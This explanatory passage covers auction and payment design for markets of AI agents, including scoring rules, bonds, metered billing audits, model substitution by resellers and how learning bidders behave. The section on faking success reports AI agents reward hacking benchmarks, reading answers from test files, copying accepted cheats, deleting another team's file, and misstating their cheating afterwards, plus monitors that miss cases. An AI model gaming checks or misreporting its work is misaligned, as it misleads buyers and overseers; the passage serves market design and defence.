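A buyer may want accurate probabilities for its records as well as a good choice of agent. It can pay for them with a proper scoring rule, a payment that is highest on average when a forecaster states what it really believes. The Brier score provides one:

Payment = $1 × (1 − (*p* − *y*)²)

B earns 76 cents on average if it states its true probability of success, 60%, and 64 cents if it states 95%.

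Twelve cents is too little to deter B from exaggerating, because the lie gained B $1.50 under the price based on claimed quality. The buyer would have to multiply the scoring payment by more than twelve to cancel that gain. Combining a small scoring payment with Porter and colleagues' rule, under which the lie already loses money, is cheaper. A bonus of up to ten cents for the winner's forecast gives the winner a reason to state the exact probability. The bonus also makes winning slightly more attractive, so agents may understate their costs a little, but the wrong agent can win only if its surplus is within ten cents of the best.

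The buyer sees outcomes only for the agents it hires, so an agent that always loses has no track record. When bidding against A, the overconfident version of B from the forecasting example wins only the tasks where it states 90%. The buyer eventually learns that B succeeds on 83% of those tasks, but never learns that B would succeed on 25% of the tasks where it states 70%.

One repair is to assign a small share of tasks at random, for a fee set in advance, and score the forecasts on those tasks. Giving a task to B instead of A loses $2.00 of surplus, and giving it to C loses 50 cents. If each agent receives 1% of tasks this way, the average loss is 2.5 cents per task. Estimating B's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 attempts, which cost $184 in lost surplus and require 9,200 tasks at that rate. The scoring payment also has to grow, because the buyer has only a 1%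 chance of scoring a losing agent's forecast. A $10 payment at that chance has the same average effect as a ten-cent payment on every task.

Running B alongside A can be cheaper than replacing A. The extra attempt costs $1 but, if the agents' successes are independent, raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 90% to 96%, which is worth 60 cents. The 92 attempts then cost about $37. This wouldn't work as well for C, whose attempts cost more than the value they add.

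### When agents can fake success

All of these payments depend on a check of the finished work. If an agent can make failed work pass, Porter and colleagues' rule rewards it for passing the check, not for doing the task. The agent has a strong incentive to make failed work pass, because a pass is worth the full $10 to it.

Suppose B can get three-quarters of its failed attempts through the check. It then passes 90% of the time and can honestly report a 90% chance of passing. It beats A and makes an average profit of $1.00, while the buyer keeps $4.00 instead of $6.50. B can profitably outbid A whenever more than half of B's failed attempts pass the check.

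Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios. The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results that also gives the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure.

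| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer cannot use these rates directly in the calculation for B, because they count cheating across all runs, not the share of failures that an agent disguises. They also include other kinds of misconduct, such as an example in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, of an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was still using. The differences between models are still large enough to matter when choosing a bidder.

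Cheating can greatly inflate pass rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reported an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, which might not bother a buyer that just wants a working answer. Others read the answer from the test system's files, which wouldn't exist in a real job.

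The strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under at least one warning. Financial penalties may therefore work mainly by changing which models operators choose, rather than how a given model behaves during a job.

Visible tests are especially risky as a condition for payment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A market should therefore keep submissions private, including rejected ones.

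Hidden tests are harder to game, but they let the buyer cheat. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, a buyer saves $10 by keeping good work and calling it a failure. To prevent this, the buyer could publish a digital fingerprint of the tests before the auction, as bidders can do with sealed bids, and then let a third party run the tests.

Reviewers can catch some of what tests miss. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to examine the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, but treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people check the cheating its tool flagged, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases the tool missed. A buyer in an open market may also see only the finished work, unless it requires full logs or runs the job on its own machines. Asking the agent is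 not a substitute for review, because models asked about their cheating afterwards said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

A buyer can also test bidders for cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to tasks, and software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. By mixing a few such tasks in with real ones, a buyer could estimate how often each bidder cheats without judging every submission.

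Random reviews need large penalties to deter faking. If the buyer reviews one job in five and always recognises a fake, an agent that has failed still has an 80% chance of collecting $10 by faking success. The penalty for getting caught has to exceed $40 to make that unprofitable. If each review costs $2, the reviews add an average of 40 cents per job.

Delaying payment works when faults show up in use. Suppose half of B's disguised failures are discovered within 30 days, and the buyer withholds the $10 until then. B's chance of collecting it falls from 90% to 75%, and B now loses an average of 50 cents by outbidding A. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay costs the agent about 8 cents per successful job.

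## Handling bids below cost and bills above the bid

An agent that bids below its cost loses money on average unless it recovers the loss later or someone else bears it. Sometimes the buyer bears it, through abandoned work or extra charges, so a buyer that receives a very low bid needs to work out why the agent made it.

| Reason for the low bid | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Error | The agent loses money and raises its bids after seeing its own results |
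| Winner's curse | The agent's cost estimates are right on average, but too low on the jobs it wins |
| Buying a reputation | A new agent bids low, then raises its prices as its record grows |
| A provider's subsidy | Agents on one provider's models all bid low at once, whoever operates them |
| A plan to charge more later | Final bills exceed bids, or the agent asks for more money mid-job |
| Limited liability | The operator has little money and abandons jobs that turn out to be expensive |

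These patterns can be hard to tell apart because a buyer rarely sees an agent's true cost. The buyer can learn more by randomly varying the terms on similar jobs. If low bids disappear when the buyer asks for a deposit, the likely reason is limited liability. If they disappear when the result won't count towards the agent's public record, the agent was probably bidding low to build a reputation. If they disappear when the contract rules out extra charges, the agent was planning to add some. Low bids that continue under all three changes suggest error or a subsidy, and a subsidy should show up across a provider's customers.

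A subsidised bid is cheap for the buyer while the subsidy lasts. But rivals may leave the market and the provider may then raise its prices, so the buyer should avoid depending on that provider.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a job would cost any agent $2, but each agent estimates the cost separately, and the estimates are spread evenly between $1 and $3. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of three averages $1.50 and the lowest of six averages $1.29. If agents bid their estimates under the first-price rule, the agent with the lowest estimate wins, and it loses an average of 50 cents against two rivals and 71 cents against five. Economists call this the winner's curse.

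The second-price rule reduces the loss by paying the winner the second-lowest estimate. With three bidders, that payment averages $2.00, and the winner breaks even on average. With six, it averages $1.57, and the winner loses an average of 43 cents. Bidding one's own estimate was the best strategy only when agents knew their costs. Here, an agent should base its bid on what the task would probably cost if its own estimate were the lowest. Under the first-price rule with six bidders, it should add 71 cents to its estimate before adding any profit.

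Language models have made this mistake in experiments. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 models bid in second-price auctions for a prize worth the same to everyone. Each model saw an estimate of the prize's value that could be up to $20 too high or too low. The models did not correct for the winner's curse, and as the number of bidders rose from two to six, the median winner's profit fell and losses became more frequent. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may reason better about what winning implies.

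A buyer can weaken the curse by publishing how many tokens similar jobs used, which should bring the estimates closer together.

### When the bidder cannot pay for failure

Under the success-contingent rule, B could win by claiming a 95% chance of success, but it then earned $3 for success and owed $7 for failure. If B's operator has no money to take, B risks only its $1 of computing and makes a profit:

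0.6 × $3 − $1 = $0.80

A bond is money that a bidder deposits and loses if it fails to deliver. With a bond of *D*, B's average profit is $0.80 − 0.4 × *D*, so B loses money on average if the bond is above $2.

A $2 bond does not deter every agent from exaggerating. An agent with a cost of $2 and an 85% chance of success offers a surplus of $6.50, so it should lose to A. If it exaggerates enough to win, it still makes an average of 25 cents with the $2 bond. A bond of at least $3.67 is needed to deter it. Only a bond of $7, the full charge for failure, deters every agent whose surplus is below A's.

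Honest bidders have to deposit the money too, and A's deposit would be the $6.50 it owes on failure. Locking that up for 30 days at 10% interest costs only about 5 cents, but the total deposit can be a much bigger obstacle. An operator that completes 100 jobs a day needs $19,500 in deposits if buyers hold each bond for 30 days. An operator with $1,000 can take only about five jobs a day, however good its agent is. If buyers release each bond within an hour, the same $1,000 covers about 150 jobs an hour. Bonds therefore suit work that a buyer can check quickly, and they shut out small operators when faults take weeks to appear. A third party should hold the money, because a buyer that keeps forfeited bonds gains by rejecting good work.

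*Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) models how limited liability affects who wins. All firms face the same uncertain cost and differ only in their assets. Suppose a job costs $1 three times in four and $5 otherwise, for an average of $2. A firm with plenty of assets bids $2. A firm with no assets goes bankrupt when the cost is $5, so it considers only the $1 case and bids $1. In between, bids rise with assets, and a firm with $1.50 in assets bids $1.50.

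The poorest firm therefore wins, and more competition makes this worse. If one firm in ten is too poor to survive the bad outcome, such a firm wins 27% of auctions with three bidders and 65% of auctions with ten. The model leaves out the main benefit of competition, which is that an extra bidder may have lower costs than the others.

The model is theoretical, but Calveras and colleagues cite business records showing that more than 80,000 US contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion. US public buyers require surety bonds, in which a specialist company guarantees that the contractor will finish. The surety loses money when a contractor fails, so it has a strong reason to check the contractor's finances and skills before guaranteeing the work. In the model, these bonds reduce very low bids and sometimes eliminate them, though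 covering the whole contract price, as US bonds do, can be more than necessary.

AI agents fit the model quite well, because the cost of a run varies widely and an agent can stop working. Suppose an agent wins the job above at a price of $2, spends $1 and learns that it needs another $4. Stopping loses the $2 payment but saves $4, so the agent does better to stop unless it would forfeit a bond of more than $2.

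### Low prices and poor performance in Italy

Public works auctions in Turin provide evidence of what happens when low bids win and contractors can renegotiate. Until 2003, Italian public bodies awarded most public works by an average-bid rule, which automatically rejected the lowest prices. After a collusion case, the Municipality of Turin switched to first-price auctions in January 2003, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which kept other public bodies from copying it until 2006. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) compared the changes in Turin with those in similar places that kept the old rule.

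| Effect of switching to first-price auctions | Municipality of Turin |
|---|---|
| Winning discount | Up by 13% of the reserve price |
| Cost overrun | Up by 6% of the reserve price |
| Delay | Up by 28% of the contract's planned length |

Decarolis estimates that renegotiation cancelled at least half of the savings from lower prices. In the County, the discount rose by only 8%. Overruns and delays rose about a third as much as in the Municipality, and the increases were not statistically significant.

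Decarolis links the difference to how carefully officials checked low bids. Both bodies took longer to award contracts after the switch, but the increase was almost twice as large in the County. Screening prevented worse performance, but it delayed awards and reduced the initial savings by about a third. The comparison covers only two public bodies, so other differences between them could also have mattered. Italian contractors usually had to provide guarantees of only 20% of the reserve price, compared with 100% for US federal works, so the results may not apply to markets that require full bonds.

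### Rules for bids that look too low

Procurement officials call a suspiciously low bid an "abnormally low tender". They can examine each one, as Turin did, but paying an engineer to do this makes no sense for a ten-dollar job. The average-bid rule automates the decision, but it gives bidders something new to manipulate.

Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 and 30%. The Italian rule first sets aside the top and bottom tenth, here 30% and 8%, and averages the rest, which gives 13.6%. It then averages the remaining discounts above 13.6%, which gives 15.75%. The contract goes to the firm with the highest discount below that figure, which is 15%. The firm offering 30% loses even if it could do good work at that price.

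Suppose one owner submitted the bids of 8, 10 and 18%. If it changes the first two to 20%, the averages rise to 16% and 19.3%, and its 18% bid wins. The owner never meant to win with the other two bids. An operator can create extra agent identities much more cheaply than a builder can set up companies, so this rule would be even easier to manipulate in an agent market.

The average-bid rule also fails when firms don't coordinate. Each firm tries to guess the average bid, so its own bid reveals little about its cost. In the equilibrium Decarolis describes, every firm asks for the full reserve price and the winner is random. *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (Decarolis 2017) estimated firms' costs from first-price auctions and simulated the rule, which failed to select the lowest bidder in two-thirds of cases.

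A better automatic rule would accept a low bid but require a larger deposit. An efficient agent would lose only the interest on the deposit, but one that planned to abandon expensive jobs would lose the whole deposit. Italy once required larger deposits from firms that won with very high discounts, but later replaced that rule with the average-bid rule.

### Fixed prices and metered bills

Under a fixed-price contract, the agent bears the loss if the job takes more computing than expected. Under a metered contract, the buyer pays for the tokens or hours used, so the winning bid is only an estimate. An agent could quote $1 for a job that might cost $1 or $5, win the auction and then bill the buyer $5.

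Fixed prices work well when the operator has many jobs. Across 100 independent jobs of this kind, the average cost would usually fall between $1.65 and $2.35, so the operator could quote slightly more than $2 and still cover the expensive runs. A buyer with a single job cannot spread the risk this way.

Metering can suit a buyer that does not know exactly what it wants. If a fixed-price task changes after the award, the winner can charge a high price for the change, because replacing the winner would waste the work already done. Decarolis summarises a theory by the economists Bajari and Tadelis that simple projects should have a detailed design and a fixed price, while complex ones should have a looser design and reimbursement of costs. A later study of private construction contracts in California supported the theory. By the same logic, a fixed price suits fixing a bug with a clear test,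 and metering suits an open-ended investigation. A spending cap limits the damage from a low quote, and the buyer can rank metered bids by the agents' past bills instead of their estimates.

### Checking the token count and the model

A metered bill also depends on the provider reporting token counts honestly. The operator usually relies on the provider's count, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a provider might report as four.

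Competition can make this temptation stronger. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, possibly below its own cost, and report twice as many tokens. Its customers would pay as much as before, but the lower advertised price would attract more customers. In tests with a small Llama model, a provider that reported only plausible token sequences could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the sampling settings allowed a very wide choice of words, but by only 0.28% under tighter settings.

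Velasco and colleagues prove that, among rules that add up a price for each token, only charging by the character removes this incentive. Customers can count the characters in the text they see, but not in hidden reasoning, and a provider could still profit from longer answers. A fixed price for successful work avoids both problems for the buyer, though the operator still has to check its provider's bills.

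An outside auditor with access to the model can detect inflated counts. In the method of Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to produce each answer and subtracts that from the reported count. If *E* is the difference, the auditor updates a running score *M*, which starts at 1:

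New *M* = old *M* × (1 + λ × *E*)

The constant λ sets how much each answer affects *M*. With an honest provider, the differences average zero and *M* does not tend to grow, so the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. With λ = 0.07 and one extra token per answer, *M* would pass 20 after 45 answers if there were no random variation. In simulations with small open models, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

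Audits are much weaker when the provider supplies the evidence. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest providers could pass three such audits. It recommends evidence the provider can't control, such as secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or a third party that reruns the work.

A provider can also charge for one model and run a cheaper one, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. The clearest measurements are of unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services and tested three of them in depth. They sent standard questions to 24 model endpoints and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's official service and about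 37% through the resellers.

These results do not show how often official providers substitute models, and a mismatch does not prove that a reseller intended to deceive. In a controlled test, the identification method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Ordinary benchmarks can miss more substitutions, so an auditor needs to include some hard tasks. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to run Qwen2.5-7B, which scored almost as well as GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions (42.9% against 44.6%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%).

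Partial substitution is harder to catch. A provider that sends 10% of requests to a model that costs a tenth as much saves 9% of its computing cost and leaves most answers unchanged. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also differ in their sampling settings, system prompts and software, and these differences can look like substitution if the auditor compares answers with only one reference setup. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) therefore plans how many queries an audit needs, and estimates the share of diverted requests when the auditor already has samples from the substitute.

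### Reputation and new identities

A public record of past work can make it unprofitable to bid below cost or inflate bills, even without a large deposit. An agent that makes 50 cents per job and expects 1,000 more jobs could lose $500 if a bad record kept it from getting them. It has little reason to cheat to gain $10, unless it plans to leave the market. The record is also a weaker deterrent if the operator can switch to a cheaper model and keep the better model's record.

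*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer that had chosen suppliers on price alone and then began to score their past performance too. Compliance with the safety and quality standards that inspectors checked rose from 25% to 90%. All suppliers improved, the improvement lasted, and the buyer paid virtually nothing extra.

AI-Work, the simulated gig market described earlier, combines price and reputation in a similar way. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) describe it in detail in *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets*, an earlier version of their 2026 conference paper. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains a skill. Clients see agents' prices and ratings but not their skills. A client that weights price and reputation equally ranks bids by reputation divided by price, so an agent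 rated 0.9 can charge 50% more than one rated 0.6 and rank equally.

Low bids alone did badly in this market. A simple program that always bid on the highest-paying jobs, at 80% of the budget, won 5.2% of total earnings, less than seven of the eight language models. In a separate experiment, Chiu and colleagues ran all the language-model agents on GPT-5 and told some of them to assess their own skills, study rivals and plan ahead. Those agents averaged 14.3% of earnings, compared with 9.7% for agents told only to think step by step. Self-assessment contributed most, and the planning instruction added little. When clients cared mostly about price, agents bid lower but were less skilled on average, and clients ended up worse off. Clients were also worse off when they cared little about price and agents charged more.

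The rating formula also shows how an agent could escape a bad record:

Reputation = (*r* + *W* × *a*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

Here *r* and *s* are running totals of good and bad performance, and both lose 15% of their value each round. The average rating in the market is *a*, and *W* is the weight given to that average, set to 1 in the main experiments. If *a* is 0.8, an agent that scores 0.4 on one job per round ends up with a reputation of about 0.45. If it registers under a new name, it has no record and starts at 0.80. Another score of 0.4 lowers that to 0.60, but it can register again. Chiu and colleagues did not test this tactic, and their language-model agents all began with a recorded trial performance.

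Human markets have the same weakness. Calveras and colleagues note that construction firms can easily close and reopen because they can subcontract everything. Of the 17 resellers Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 had operators whose identity was not transparent, and four had closed by the time the study appeared.

Starting every new agent at a low rating removes the advantage of switching to a new name, but it also forces honest newcomers to bid below cost to build a record. If a new agent as good as A is paid only on success and bids 50 cents below its break-even price, it loses an average of 45 cents per job, or $9 over 20 jobs. A platform could reduce this loss by giving newcomers a few test tasks for a set fee, or by attaching the record to a verified operator instead of an agent's name.

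Another option is a refundable registration deposit that the operator loses if the agent's record is bad. If B makes 80 cents per job by exaggerating, and buyers notice after ten jobs, each new name is worth $8 to its operator. A deposit above $8 therefore makes exaggerating under new names unprofitable. An honest operator pays the deposit once and gets it back, so it ties up far less money than a bond on every job.

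## Testing whether learning agents bid truthfully

Payment rules and deposits can make honest bidding profitable, but an agent that learns by trial and error still has to discover this. The proof for the second-price rule shows that no bid earns an agent more than bidding its own cost. A learning agent may still not settle on that bid, because many other bids often earn just as much.

Suppose A and B compete for the same kind of task every day, at costs of $2 and $1, and both always complete it. B bids $1 and wins. A earns nothing whether it bids $2, $3 or $5, so it can't learn from its results to prefer bidding its true cost. If A's bid drifts to $5, the buyer pays B $5 instead of $2. B learns little about its best bid either, because every bid below A's wins the job at the same price. Both agents may also be changing their bids, so a bid that did well last week can do badly today.

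### One learning step

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two bidders that use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each possible bid. The bidders compete for an item worth 1 to each of them, and the highest bid wins. The same game becomes a procurement auction if each agent's cost is $2 and the buyer pays at most $3. Bidding 0.30 for the item then corresponds to asking $2.70 for the job, since the winner earns 0.70 either way. The dollar figures below use this conversion.

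The agent usually picks the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. After each auction, it updates the estimate for the bid it used:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × highest estimate in the table)

Banchio and Skrzypacz set α, the weight of the latest result, to 0.05 and γ, the weight of future profit, to 0.99. Suppose both agents ask for $2.70 and each wins half the jobs. Each makes an average of 35 cents per auction, which is worth $35 in the long run at this γ. One agent then tries $2.65, which its table values at $34. It wins and makes 65 cents:

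0.95 × $34 + 0.05 × ($0.65 + 0.99 × $35) = $34.07

After about 29 such wins, the agent's estimate for $2.65 passes $35 and it switches to that bid. Its rival then loses at $2.70, so the rival's estimate for $2.70 falls until the rival tries another bid. If the rival also moves to $2.65, the agents split the jobs again, but each averages only 32.5 cents. The first agent's estimate for $2.70 is still about $35, because it has hardly used that bid since switching. It eventually returns to $2.70, and the rival can follow.

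Banchio and Skrzypacz ran this contest 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. Under the second-price rule, the price settled at $2.05, the lowest bid they allowed. Under the first-price rule, it averaged $2.76.

They attribute the gap to how far agents undercut their rivals. Under the first-price rule, the most profitable way to beat a rival is to undercut it by a single step, so the agents stay close to their old price and can easily return to it. Under the second-price rule, a winner receives its rival's bid however far it undercuts, so it has no reason to stay close.

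Banchio and Skrzypacz found less support for other explanations. Agents that experimented only with neighbouring bids produced almost the same gap. Agents that started with high prices still became competitive under the second-price rule, as long as they experimented enough. The researchers also tried prices that mixed the winning and losing bids. None of these mixtures makes one bid best against every rival bid, yet the agents still competed when the losing bid made up nearly all of the price.

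Announcing the winning bid largely solved the problem. An agent told that its rival asked for $2.65 can calculate that a bid of $2.70 would have earned nothing, and can lower its estimate of what $2.70 earns without trying that bid again. When agents updated their estimates for every bid this way, first-price bids fell to about $2.10. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it switched its display-advertising auctions to the first-price rule. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents with a memory of past bids might instead use the information to coordinate.

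These results depend heavily on how the agents learn. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the uncompetitive outcomes depend on the agents' starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz set very high so that agents would try every bid. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the price rule made little difference when bidders used Q-learning, and the number of bidders mattered more. The second-price rule was better for the auctioneer when bidders used two other learning methods, but the first-price rule was better when they used algorithms that pace their spending.

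### When owners mislead their own agents

An operator has to tell its bidding agent what the work costs, and the operator may misreport it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied this choice in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. An agent's regret is the extra profit it would have made by using the best single bid throughout. A regret-minimizing agent learns to bid so that its average regret approaches zero.

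The main method they simulated, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight. After each auction, the agent works out what each bid would have earned and increases the weights of those that would have done well. The higher a bid's weight, the more often the agent uses it.

Suppose two such agents have costs of $2.00 and $2.50, the buyer pays at most $3, and neither agent bids below its cost. Under the second-price rule, the cheaper agent soon learns to bid below $2.50. All its bids in that range earn the same, so it spreads its choices evenly among them. The other agent then loses and earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and its bids stay scattered between $2.50 and $3. The buyer pays about $2.73 instead of the $2.50 it would pay if both agents bid truthfully.

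An operator can exploit this by lying to its own agent about its cost. If the operator's cost is $2.60 and its rival's is $2.50, an agent that is told the true cost loses almost every auction. If the operator tells its agent that the cost is $2.00, the agent learns to win every time and receives about $2.73, for a profit of 13 cents per task. The work then goes to the agent with the higher cost.

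Under the first-price rule, the cheaper agent in the original pair learns to ask for just under $2.50 and wins almost every time. An operator whose agent wins is therefore paid close to the other operator's reported cost, as in a second-price auction, so each operator does best by telling its agent its true cost. The proof assumes that the agents' bids settle into a stable pattern, which they did in simulations, though very slowly when costs were equal. The buyer still doesn't learn the winner's cost, because the agent asks for almost $2.50 when its cost is $2.00.

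### Why the two results fit together

| | Banchio and Skrzypacz | Kolumbus and Nisan |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Fixed and equal | Fixed and usually unequal |
| What an agent updates | Only the bid it used | Every possible bid |
| Under the first-price rule | Prices stay high | The price falls to the second-lowest cost |
| Under the second-price rule | The price falls to cost | The loser stops learning and the price stays too high |

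The first-price results differ because the agents receive different feedback. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let their agents update the estimated value of every possible bid, not only the one they had placed, the agents competed, as agents do in Kolumbus and Nisan's model.

The second-price results differ because of costs. If both agents have a cost of $2, a losing agent can always find a lower bid that wins at a profit until both bids are close to $2, so it keeps getting useful feedback. If one agent has a lower cost, it can shut the other out completely, and the loser's results no longer show which bids are better.

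Changing costs can restore the feedback, because an agent that is too expensive for one task may be the cheapest for the next, so its bid matters again. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves that a broad class of learning agents learns to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if their values are drawn from a distribution and they start with a period of exploration. This is encouraging for markets with varied AI jobs, but a market where the same agent is always cheapest is closer to Kolumbus and Nisan's model.

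*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) found that learning speed also affects whether agents come to bid truthfully. When bidders have fixed values and learn using multiplicative weights, the runner-up never becomes truthful if the winner learns at least as fast. If the runner-up learns faster, it does become truthful under the second-price rule.

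A buyer can add some randomness to its auction, though it can't control how fast its bidders learn. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that agents learn to bid truthfully if bidding their true value always earns them strictly more than any other bid. They also show how to give any truthful auction this property while changing its outcomes very little.

A buyer could set aside a few tasks, choose one agent at random for each, and draw a secret price between $0 and $4. The agent gets the job at that price if it asked for less. Suppose agent A has a cost of $2 but asks for $2.80. It misses every job priced between those amounts, which costs it an average of 8 cents each time it is chosen. Asking for exactly $2 avoids the loss. Asking for $2.20 costs it only half a cent on average, so agents may need many rounds to notice the loss from a small exaggeration.

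The set-aside tasks also cost the buyer money, because some go to expensive agents or to nobody. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a more random auction and switching to the second-price rule later. Their measure of lost revenue then grows roughly with the square root of the number of auctions. If the auctioneer has to keep one rule throughout, it grows with the three-quarter power. With 100 times as many auctions, the loss is about 10 times as large if the auctioneer switches rules and 32 times as large if not.

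### Learning in chains of agents

In October 2026, Gemp and colleagues tested four learning methods in the sequential auctions described earlier. They used three price rules: first-price, standard second-price, and a second-price variant that removes the platform's subsidy by paying the seller only the second-highest bid.

The experiments don't show whether agents learn to bid truthfully, because Gemp and colleagues programmed the agents in both second-price versions to bid their full estimated value. Only the first-price agents had to learn how far below their estimated value to bid. A small neural network did this learning, while the language models stayed unchanged.

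One method, Mirror Descent, lowers an agent's bid after a win and raises it after a loss. An agent that bids 60% of its estimated value might aim for 54% after winning and 66% after losing. Another method, PPO, compares each profit with the agent's recent average. Suppose that average is 20 cents and rivals start to bid more. If the agent raises its bid and wins with a profit of 10 cents, PPO lowers the next bid because the profit is below average, even though 10 cents is better than losing.

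The success rates mentioned earlier, 73.4% with Mirror Descent and 40.0% with PPO, come from a task that involved collecting evidence from news and other sources. A single agent using the same language model without a market succeeded 48.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the market scored 85.0% with Mirror Descent and 58.0% with PPO, while the single agent scored 84.8%. On both tasks, therefore, the poorer learning method, PPO, left the buyer worse off than having no auction.

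The other two methods, Thompson Sampling and the Bayes-optimal method, failed in a simpler translation test with two competitors at each step, but worked with four. Thompson Sampling picks a bid at random around its estimate of the lowest winning bid, so it loses half the time even when the estimate is right. The Bayes-optimal method tends to bid below its estimate to protect its profit. When it loses, the loss appears to confirm the estimate, so the method stops exploring too early.

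The collapse with only one bidder per step, described earlier for the first-price rule, also happened under the subsidy-free second-price rule. An agent that left because it could not cover its costs could remove the competition at an earlier step, and the failure then spread back along the chain.

### Language models that know the rules

A language model can read the auction rules, so it may not need thousands of losses to learn how to bid. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave models a value between $0 and $49 for an item and had them bid against two rivals under the second-price rule. Four older models bid too low on average: Claude 3.5 Haiku by $0.50, Gemini 2.0 Flash by $1.60, GPT-4o by $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B by $5.30. In a procurement auction, the equivalent mistake is to ask for more than the task would cost the bidder.

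The models' written plans suggest a reason. In many of them, the models proposed bidding just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense under the first-price rule. GPT-4o planned to do this in 66% of its first-price auctions and 68% of its second-price auctions, so the payment rule made almost no difference to its strategy.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the average distance between bid and value:

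| Change to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Sets out what happens if you win or lose | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The two helpful explanations improved bids in all four models, though the evidence is weaker after correcting for the fact that Zhu and colleagues tested 20 prompts. Neither explanation made the models more likely to state the rule correctly in their plans. A buyer therefore needs to check agents' bids, because how well an agent explains the rule is weak evidence of how it will bid.

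Average underbidding also fell, to between 10 cents and $1.20, in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in small steps and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. This happened even though the last bidder pays the same price as under the second-price rule. A procurement version would start with a high price and lower it until only one agent was still willing to do the job.

Newer models made far smaller errors. Under the standard description of the rules, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two GPT models (GPT-5 and its mini version) had an average error of 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it worked out the best bid for a first-price auction. Gemini's error rose to $2.24, while the two GPT models were unaffected.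 Market operators should therefore test agents with the exact wording they plan to use.

The choice of model can affect whether bids are truthful even when the auction selects the right winner. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the right bidder won all 30 trials with the small model Llama 3.1 8B and all 30 with the newer Llama 4 Scout. The winning bid was truthful in every trial with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B.

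Models can also recover from bad advice. Shah and colleagues falsely told GPT-4 models that the best bid in a second-price auction was half their value. The models bid poorly, but they began to try other strategies after the advice failed.

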